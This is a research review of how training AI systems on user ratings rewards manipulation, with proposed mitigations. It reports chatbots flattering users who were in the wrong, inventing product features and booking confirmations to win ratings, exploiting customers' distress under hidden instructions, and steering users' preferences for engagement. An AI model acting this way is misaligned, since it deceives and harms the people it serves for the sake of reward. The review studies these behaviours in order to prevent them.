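The harmful conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and caused no more harm than it had with short ones. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a chatbot could learn to influence someone gradually over weeks. The models were also small by current standards, and more capable ones might be better at recognizing vulnerable people.

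Real people might also rate replies differently than simulated people do. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the judges were not the models' users.

Meta has tested this kind of training on its users. People using its Meta AI chatbot can hold down on a message to leave a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts. They combined its predictions with separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3), and compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts.

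| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages instead of 1. The chatbot became more cheerful, but the version with the highest weight also started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes several times in a row. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Chai's 2023 labels had the opposite bias, against replies that ended a conversation, and neither reward measured whether people got what they wanted.

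The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses closest to therapy talk. But Han and colleagues broke their results down by topic, not by type of user, so they can't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

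Real ratings might even make targeting easier to learn. Suppose 2% of users leave hearts ten times as often as everyone else. They would supply about 17% of all the hearts, so the chatbot would learn much more from each of them than from any other user.

Newer models can already use people's vulnerabilities against them when told to promote a particular option. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first checked which of two options each model recommended, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund until the researchers told it to promote the voucher. It then used the customer's money trouble as a reason to take the voucher.

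Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in no more than 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used customers' distress or money trouble to promote the goal. Taken together, the nine open models were slightly less likely to exploit a customer's admitted lack of knowledge than to exploit a knowledgeable customer's knowledge. The researchers set the goal by instruction and did not train the models on ratings, so the results show that many current models can exploit what people disclose, but not that training on ratings would teach them to.

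### Which replies people approve of

Training on ratings would be much safer if people usually gave harmful replies a thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people rated real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that risked leading a person to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed people's fears that others were plotting against them. In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which people appeared to send unchanged.

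Severe cases were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Because people use chatbots so much, that is still a large number of conversations.

The researchers studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did conversations in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted, ratings were well below average. Many of these people had already expressed regret.

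Ratings can reveal harm that people notice before they rate the chatbot. For example, someone who regrets sending a message can give a thumbs-down. But ratings can miss harm that people don't recognize, because someone who has come to believe that their colleagues are spying on them may be grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

The ratings don't prove that people liked the risky part of a conversation. People might have liked the conversation's warmth, and they had no safer reply for comparison. Those who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't, and the software that classified the conversations made mistakes.

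Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to invite risky replies. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they selected the reply it scored highest from as many as 32, the rate of risky replies changed little. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means a standard preference model may not correct the problem.

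Experiments can show more directly whether people prefer replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

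The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. Each person received replies that either approved or disapproved of how they had behaved in a dispute. The table compares the two groups.

| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
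| Their own past dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more willing to use the same source again. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who received approving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who received disapproving ones.

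Changing the tone had no significant effect on people's judgement of the dispute, so making a flattering chatbot sound less gushing might not help much. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story, and some people may have been justified in thinking they were right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of poor judgement, because they came from Reddit posts, and readers there had judged the writers to be in the wrong. All participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to come back, but not whether they did.

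People can also approve of advice that leaves them worse off. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which chatbot advisers had a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### What users know that paid raters don't

Users' ratings contain information that a company would struggle to get elsewhere. The usual alternative is to pay people to judge replies against written guidelines. These raters can check whether a recipe is clear, but a user who has cooked it knows whether it worked. Han and colleagues argue that experts' judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about, and that users' goals are too varied for any guidelines to cover.

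Ratings can also help a company predict whether people will come back. At Meta, new users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, though this is only a correlation. Complaints may be more useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and even people who are easily flattered can report a broken link or a misunderstood question.

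Models can learn to exploit paid raters too, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the person rating it. It can learn tactics that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one person. A chatbot's user, however, may have told it about their divorce, debts or drinking. Users' ratings are more informative because users know their own situations, but the chatbot could use what they have disclosed to tailor its tactics to them.

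A company could avoid some of the risk by using ratings to find problems without training directly on the ratings. Staff could read a sample of low-rated conversations and work out what went wrong. They would need to read highly rated conversations too, because those included the false booking confirmations. The company could also ask some users about the advice again a few weeks later, when they have been to the hotel or heard back from the person they wrote to.

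## When steering a person is acceptable

In the earlier worked example, a system could make a demanding user permanently easy to satisfy, after which each turn earned 0.9 instead of 0.5. Suppose the system is a tutor, and the user's second state is "has learned the subject" instead of "easy to satisfy". A hard exercise earns only 0.4 because students find it frustrating, but it has a 0.2 chance of getting the idea across, and a student who has understood is happy to go on. The numbers are the same as before, so the best policy is the same too.

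A student who has learned algebra and a user who has come to expect less therefore earn the AI the same reward. A rule against changing people would protect the user, but it would also forbid teaching the student.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares two stories with identical states, actions and rewards. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she does, even for future evenings when she will be tired again. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike.

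### Four parts of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed definitions of manipulation and found that they draw on four concepts:

- *Incentives*: influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the designers.
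- *Covertness*: the person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm*: on one definition, the person would have been better off overall without the action.

Intent is the hardest to test in software. One approach is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. The 2017 matchmaking method from Electronic Arts would adapt, because it predicts how each result affects players' chance of quitting and would choose different matches if those predictions changed. A companion that had copied its pleas from novels might keep pleading even if this drove people away.

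The table applies all four to cases from earlier sections.

| | Matchmaking that arranges a likely loss | Tutor that withholds an answer | Companion that pleads at a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if the reward is low churn | Yes, if the reward is a later test score | Yes, if the reward is more conversation |
| Intent | Yes, in the sense above | Only if the system plans for learning; a fixed rule doesn't | Unclear without a test |
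| Covertness | High: players don't know why they got this opponent | Low: students can see that the answer is missing | Mixed: the plea is obvious, its purpose may not be |
| Harm | Small per match, but it can build up | Frustration now, often more learning later | A delay for most people, perhaps more for dependent ones |

An incentive to change people isn't enough to make a system manipulative, since a good tutor has one too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a system that orders maths exercises, which would be useless if it didn't try to change what students know. An incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation either, because an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.

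Covertness better distinguishes the tutor from the matchmaker. Carroll and colleagues argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. But it is hard to say exactly what a person has to know. Players usually know that matchmaking exists, but may not know what it optimizes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it can sometimes mislead.

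To judge harm, we need a baseline. If the baseline is the person as they were before, news that corrects a false belief counts as harm. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how people would have changed without the system. For a matchmaker, "without the system" could mean matching by skill, matching at random or not playing. The weak players in the earlier four-player example lose more often than they would under skill matching, but they may have a better evening than if they hadn't played.

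### Hidden influence and careless influence

Some philosophers treat covertness as the defining feature of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert in that people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it even if they tried. Persuasion offers reasons, and coercion takes away the other acceptable options, but both usually happen in the open. By this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works without people noticing.

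The definition fits matchmaking that secretly exploits how a losing streak affects people. It fits less well when a companion says "Please don't leave, I need you!", because the user can see what it is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. Once people recognize an influence, they can take it into account.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She understands how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she starts to doubt her plans not to have children.

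Klenk also points out that, oddly, under the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it, even if the manipulator does nothing differently. The view therefore makes targets partly responsible for preventing manipulation and encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating companies.

On Klenk's view, manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get a person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. For example, a designer might send a notification because it tells the user that a friend has written, but the same notification would be manipulative if the designer sent it just to increase engagement, without caring whether it informs the user.

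This definition still depends on someone's aims, which makes it hard to apply when a companion has learned to plead without anyone intending it to. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a version based on what a design does, regardless of intent. This version clearly applies to Chai's 2023 labels, because they favoured replies that kept users writing, whether or not those replies gave users a reason to stay.

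Language models can now explain their suggestions in detail, which greatly weakens Klenk's argument that machines might be unable to aim to reveal reasons because most couldn't represent cause and effect. But a model that can give reasons may still learn to leave them out if its reward doesn't depend on giving them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts often define manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening people's capacity to reason. An open plea is more likely to count as manipulation under the second definition.

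Neither philosophical account settles when steering is acceptable. Klenk's covers much ordinary selling, as well as parents who get a small child to do something without explaining why. It could also cover a tutor that withholds answers without saying why. Klenk accepts this breadth because manipulation, in this sense, isn't always wrong. Susser and colleagues consider manipulation a threat to personal autonomy, but they also allow that a greater benefit can justify it. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that people can be manipulated and still be autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. For companions, that would mean testing whether months of pleas to stay make people less able to leave when they want to.

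### The person before, after or on reflection

A system could instead defer to the person it steers, but that person may change their mind. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

Deferring to the earlier Alice protects her from pressure and temptation, but it also prevents her from changing her mind for good reasons. Deferring to the later Alice gives the assistant an incentive to change her. If it is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

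The philosopher Jon Elster studied a related problem in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's *adaptive preferences* form unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something one can't have. This differs from deliberately changing one's own desires, as when someone decides to learn to enjoy running.

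When Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, his contentment is poor evidence that he is better off without them. High ratings from players who have got used to having no influence over a story are likewise poor evidence that they are better off without it. Someone who talks to a companion every evening might decide that friends are too much trouble, partly because those evenings have left no time to make any. Losing interest in what is out of reach can also be sensible, as when a 40-year-old gives up on becoming a professional footballer. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the preference formed, which a rating doesn't show.

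Another option is to ask what people would want if they had full information, no pressure and plenty of time to reflect. Nobody can collect ratings from people under those conditions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that this standard is not neutral. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they might not accept calm reflection as the test.

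Franklin and colleagues propose studying what people want their preferences to be and how they want those preferences to form. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to enjoy Spanish practice. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences change. The same learner might welcome interesting exercises but object to reminders designed to make them feel guilty. Franklin and colleagues call for a new field, "Preference Science", and offer a framework for it but don't test it.

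Companies could start by asking people how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. Afterwards, it could ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But a company that earns money from people's time may not like the answers, and it would be wrong to satisfy some of these preferences. The system might also change how people want to be influenced.

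*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system can shift people's preferences, compared with how they would develop under a baseline policy. If preferences can't be observed, developers can compare what people choose in a fixed situation. Suppose 60% of students would choose a hard exercise after a month with the baseline tutor, but only 40% would after a month with the new one. The difference is 20 percentage points, the same as if the new tutor had raised the figure to 80%. A limit on the size of the change therefore restricts good teaching as much as flattery. A limit on its speed at least gives people time to notice a harmful change.

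### Eight possible objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. The objectives differ mainly in whose preferences the system uses to judge what happens.

| Objective | How the system judges each turn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences on that turn | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
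| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives no credit for improving on those preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As in real-time reward, but the system must leave people's preferences to develop as they would without it | Rules out useful influence |
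| Myopic reward | By the person's current preferences, with no planning ahead | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences the person could come to have | May allow the system to do nothing |

Training on initial reward can do harm even though it gives no credit for satisfying new preferences. If someone starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot trained this way may keep encouraging those patterns. Initial reward can also push people to change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he will hate it once he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

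The story of Bob and Diana shows how two of the other objectives work. The original person is Bob before he believes in conspiracies or Diana while she is tired, and the changed person is Bob as a conspiracy theorist or Diana with energy. Each gives these ratings per turn:

| Action | Original person's rating | Changed person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Influence | −100 | 100 |

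**Final reward.** The person scores the whole interaction as they are at the end of it. If the system influences them on all three turns of a short interaction, the changed person gives a total of 300. If it does nothing, the original person gives 30. The system therefore chooses influence, so Diana gets her workout and Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. It would choose influence even with only one turn, for a score of 100 instead of 10.

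**ParetoUD** only allows a policy if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This condition is called *unambiguous desirability*, the "UD" in the name. "Pareto" means that among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Over three turns, the original person gives doing nothing a total of 30. Even one attempt at influence lowers this to −100 + 10 + 10 = −80, so the original person vetoes it. The system therefore has to do nothing on every turn, which keeps Bob safe but leaves Diana on the couch.

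The same rule would stop a tutor from giving hard exercises to a student who hates them. But if the original person rated being influenced at 10 or more, the system could go ahead, because the changed person already prefers it. A student who takes a difficult course to learn might well give that rating.

The paper concludes that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious. Its examples are very small and use invented numbers, but they show that each objective can fail. The paper is also more cautious about Diana than many readers might be. It rates leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess.

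One objection is that Bob and Diana only look alike because the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether exercise is good for Diana. The paper replies that developers can't record everything relevant in people's ratings. That is a good reason not to rely on one objective for every situation, but a narrow product may need only one extra measurement, such as a test for the algebra student.

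### Measures from outside the system

A tutor can be checked with a test that doesn't depend on how students feel about it. In the Turkish trial described earlier, an exam without AI revealed a loss that didn't show up in practice scores or students' impressions. The test has to come from outside the tutor, because the tutor's estimate of mastery can be wrong in the same way as its lessons.

Using a test still means choosing whose preferences count, as the privileged reward in the table does. Someone decided that algebra is worth learning and that the exam measures it. But schools, parents and students broadly accept such choices, and can argue about the syllabus without knowing how the tutor works. People agree much less about such choices for games and companions.

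A game company can measure whether matches are close, whether players say they had fun and whether they come back. None of these measures is enough to show whether a matchmaker treats people well, because some players want close matches and others want easy ones. Similarly, one player may remember a game master's story for years while another finds it frustrating.

Companion apps can be assessed with measures such as loneliness questionnaires and records of time spent with friends, but it is hard to decide how to use these measures because users want different things. Someone who uses a companion for fun may not want it to improve their social life, just as people don't expect novels to do so. Another person may have downloaded the same app because they were lonely, and a pleasant evening with it could still fail to help them.

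People can agree more easily on what counts as harm than on what makes a good companion. Few would defend a companion that repeatedly keeps someone up after they have said they need to sleep, or a game that gets players to spend money they had decided not to spend. Developers can look for such cases without settling the harder question. However, a product that avoids all of them could still slowly lower people's expectations of it.

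### Whether consent and disclosure are enough

People who know how a system will steer them and agree to it might not need an outside measure of whether the steering is good for them. A player who asks for a frightening story has little reason to object to being frightened, and no test has to show that the story benefited them. Carroll and colleagues note that people could consent to a recommender that gets them to learn more mathematics. People want such different things from games and companions that consent may be a better standard there than any measure a researcher could impose.

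Consent has to cover the steering that actually takes place. A player who agrees to a game master's story hasn't agreed to spend more time or money. In matchmaking, all the affected players would have to agree, not just the one who gets an easy match.

Disclosure should help most when the influence depends on being hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, argues that the most dangerous manipulation works without people fully realizing how or why their judgement is changing. But Klenk's marketing expert understood the advertisements, and they still affected her. A label saying "this character is trying to keep you here" might not stop someone from feeling guilty about leaving. Companies can also disclose only what they know, and a trained system may use tactics its designers don't understand.

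Timing matters too, because steering can change whether people approve of it. A company could ask people both before and after:

| | Approves afterwards | Objects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved before** | A student who wanted to learn algebra | Derek, who wanted to be a poet |
| **Objected before** | Bob, and Diana if asked while tired | A user who is annoyed by a companion's pleas |

When both answers agree, they are a good guide unless there is separate evidence of harm. Derek needs an easy way to stop. Bob and Diana remain difficult cases because they object at first and approve later.

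It can help to ask Diana at a better time. She has been both tired and energetic before, so she could decide one morning whether she wants nudges that evening. Before the system changes him, Bob has never been a conspiracy theorist, and afterwards his approval comes from the beliefs it gave him. Someone new to companion apps is in a similar position, because they can't know how attached they will become. A few weeks away from the app might show whether they still approve of the change once the attachment has faded. A break wouldn't work for Bob, because his new beliefs could easily survive it.

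## Training methods that reduce the incentive to steer

The filters, safety data and minimum-demand rules described earlier can block particular kinds of steering, but other kinds still earn reward. Other methods change how much reward steering earns.

We can compare these methods using the earlier worked example. Serving a demanding user earns 0.5 per turn, while an attempt to steer earns 0.4 and has a 0.2 chance of making every later turn worth 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total reward is 7.2 for steering and 5.0 for serving the user.

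### Shortening the horizon

The simplest method is to lower the discount factor below about 0.56, where serving becomes the better choice. Developers don't need a model of the user or a definition of manipulation to do this.

A short horizon doesn't prevent steering that raises reward immediately, such as flattery. It also removes the incentive to pursue long-term benefits. If the second state is "has learned the subject", a tutor with a discount factor below 0.56 never sets the hard exercise.

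The protection can also fail when a company selects among several versions of a system. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with *context swapping*, which trains several learners at once and repeatedly moves each one to a different copy of the environment. A learner that changes its surroundings then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next.

A company could do something similar by rotating users among versions. Suppose one version always serves, another always steers, and users switch between them every turn. Both versions then get the same mix of demanding and easy users. They score equally well with easy users, and the serving version scores better with demanding ones, so it comes out ahead no matter how late the company compares them. But rotation would also hide the benefits of a good tutor, because its students would then do well with the other versions too.

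In the two small test environments described earlier, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary learners. The main exception was a setting with ten learners and selection after every turn, where agents still gave up current reward for future reward up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the simulated news service.

### Scoring actions as if the person hadn't changed

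An article can earn a click because the reader already likes the topic, and it can earn later clicks by making the reader like the topic more. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose giving a system credit for the first effect but not the second. A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward an action produces through chosen causal paths.

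Designers first decide which parts of a person, such as political beliefs, the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. The paper calls these parts *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and that deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. Designers then estimate how the delicate parts would develop without the system's influence, and calculate the reward as if they had developed that way. For the estimate, designers can freeze the delicate parts at their current values, assume a simple rule for natural drift, or simulate what would happen under a default policy they trust.

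In the worked example, the system scores every turn as if the user were still demanding. At a discount factor of 0.9, steering is then worth 4.0 and serving is worth 5.0, and steering is worth less than serving at any horizon. The system can still plan ahead in other ways, such as building loyalty through good service.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. The method removes the agent's incentive to cause a change but still lets it respond to changes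 that have already happened.

They also tested it in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommender could try to influence. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift didn't stop, because these simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat, and an accurate recommender shifts them faster because it shows the same topics more often. This helps explain why context swapping failed there. It slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommender more accurate, which increased the drift.

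Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that a system rarely harms it by accident. The paper acknowledges that stability is hard to prove. Attachment to a companion may well be unstable, since it grew in the four-week UK trial described earlier even though the companions weren't learning from users' responses.

This approach also rewards immediate flattery. If a flattering reply earns 0.55 from a demanding user and another reply earns 0.5, the system prefers the flattering one even if it ignores every later change in the user. With a tutor, if designers treat students' knowledge as delicate, so that the tutor gets no credit for changing it, a hard exercise earns 0.4 against 0.5 for the alternative and the tutor never sets it. Designers would have to let the tutor gain from what students learn but not from other changes, such as a growing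 dependence on praise, although one exercise can affect both.

The calculation also needs a good model of the person, because nobody can observe how the same student would have developed without the tutor's last ten choices. Experiments alone generally can't determine effects that unfold over several steps, so developers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

### Penalising change

A developer can penalize the system for changes in the person instead of ignoring them. In the worked example, at a discount factor of 0.9, an attempt to steer loses 0.1 in immediate reward but adds an average of 0.72 in later reward (0.08 × 9). The penalty per attempt must therefore exceed the difference, 0.62, to remove the incentive to steer. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to exceed 7.82, so a penalty that works for one horizon can be far too small for a longer one.

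Designers must also decide which changes to penalise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, avoid having to define a harmful change. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust and penalise departures from those. One is no change at all. The other is the change a person would undergo with random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. (They correspond to the initial and natural shifts rewards among the eight objectives described earlier.)

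To measure how far a person's preferences have moved from a safe shift, researchers score the items the person chose twice, once by the person's actual preferences and once by the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. The gap between the scores is large when someone enjoys what they now watch but wouldn't have enjoyed it under the safe shift. In training, the system's reward is the sum of three scores for each item, based on the person's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences that random recommendations would have produced.

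In the worked example, serving a demanding user earns 0.5 on all three, for a total of 1.5 per turn. Suppose that user would have rated the replies that satisfy them after steering at only 0.2. A turn after successful steering then earns 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3, so steering lowers the total reward however long the system's horizon is. If they would have rated those replies at 0.4, the turn earns 1.7, and a system with a long enough horizon would still steer.

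Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes shift towards what they expect to see. Some tastes made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The table shows total scores over a session. All three recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
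|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender drew users towards a single taste, and the short-sighted one did so less strongly. With the penalty, users' tastes stayed much closer to both safe shifts. The paper describes the drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept without a good reason. The higher scores in the last two columns are unsurprising, since training rewarded them directly.

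A real company can't read its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of past sessions. The penalty had a similar benefit for recommenders trained against this model, whose three scores totalled 15.5 with it and 3.4 without it. But the model estimated the unpenalised total at 7.2, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on it would have picked the right recommender but badly underestimated how much the other one changed people.

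Preferences are also hard to infer from behaviour because people partly form them while answering or choosing. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people judged the same medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die. The paper proposes a cap on how far a system may shift preferences. This has the same measurement problem, but unlike a penalty, a cap wouldn't need to rise with the horizon.

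The table below compares the methods described so far on the worked example, including a version in which steering is rewarded immediately. The discount factor is 0.9, except in the second row, where it is 0.

| Training | Serving | Steering, if it earns 0.4 now | Steering, if it earns 0.55 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Current turn only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Person held fixed | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
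| Penalty of 1 per attempt | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Only the penalty on preference change prevents steering that earns an immediate reward, and only because each attempt might also change the user's preferences. The penalty would not apply to a false booking confirmation, which can earn a high rating without changing anyone's preferences.

### Ratings after the outcome

Another remedy is to collect ratings only after users know the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on this idea. The method simulates outcomes (*hindsight simulation*) because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical.

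Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them before buying one or none. In ordinary training, a language model playing the customer judged the chatbot straight after the customer's decision. With hindsight simulation, that model was first told whether the product met the customer's requirement. The researchers argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they contain errors, because the chatbot can't influence them by making a product sound better.

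With ordinary training, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual results got steadily worse. In one case, the ordinarily trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of the two chatbots, using requirements the researchers had set.

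| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

A survey at the end of the chat would have found no real difference between them. The study is good evidence about advice whose results people can check soon afterwards, but much weaker evidence about conversations whose effects on someone's friendships take months to appear.

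In the worked example, suppose users rate a flattering reply 0.55 immediately but only 0.3 once they have seen its results. Waiting for the second rating makes serving the better choice. But a user who has become easy to satisfy will still give 0.9 in hindsight, because their high rating comes from changed standards rather than missing information. Waiting longer, say six months, could make this worse because it gives the system more time to change the user before they give the rating.

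Training can fail quickly when a system guesses from people's reactions whether it succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small shopping assistant that learned each night from the day's conversations with simulated users. Some users who hadn't got what they wanted thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the assistant counted a few of these conversations as successes. In three of five runs, training on one to three of these misjudged conversations on the first night reduced its test scores to almost nothing, and they never recovered. After 14 days, the average score across the five runs was 22.5, compared with 62.0 when the assistant learned from the true outcomes.

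### Delayed tests and outside judges

Developers can train a tutor on test results instead of a later rating. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a tutor's reward depends on how often a simulated student solves the problem correctly after the conversation. The student could repeat an answer that the tutor gave away, so several language models also judge the teaching. In one version, a conversation that fails this check gets a fixed penalty however well the student does. A new problem, as in the Eedi trial described earlier, would be a better test.

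*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a much shorter delay. It scores each possible reply by the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct and by GPT-4o's assessment of the teaching. The resulting 8-billion-parameter tutor raised predicted student success more than the alternatives did and matched GPT-4o on teaching quality. The researchers left trials with real students and rewards based on post-conversation tests to future work.

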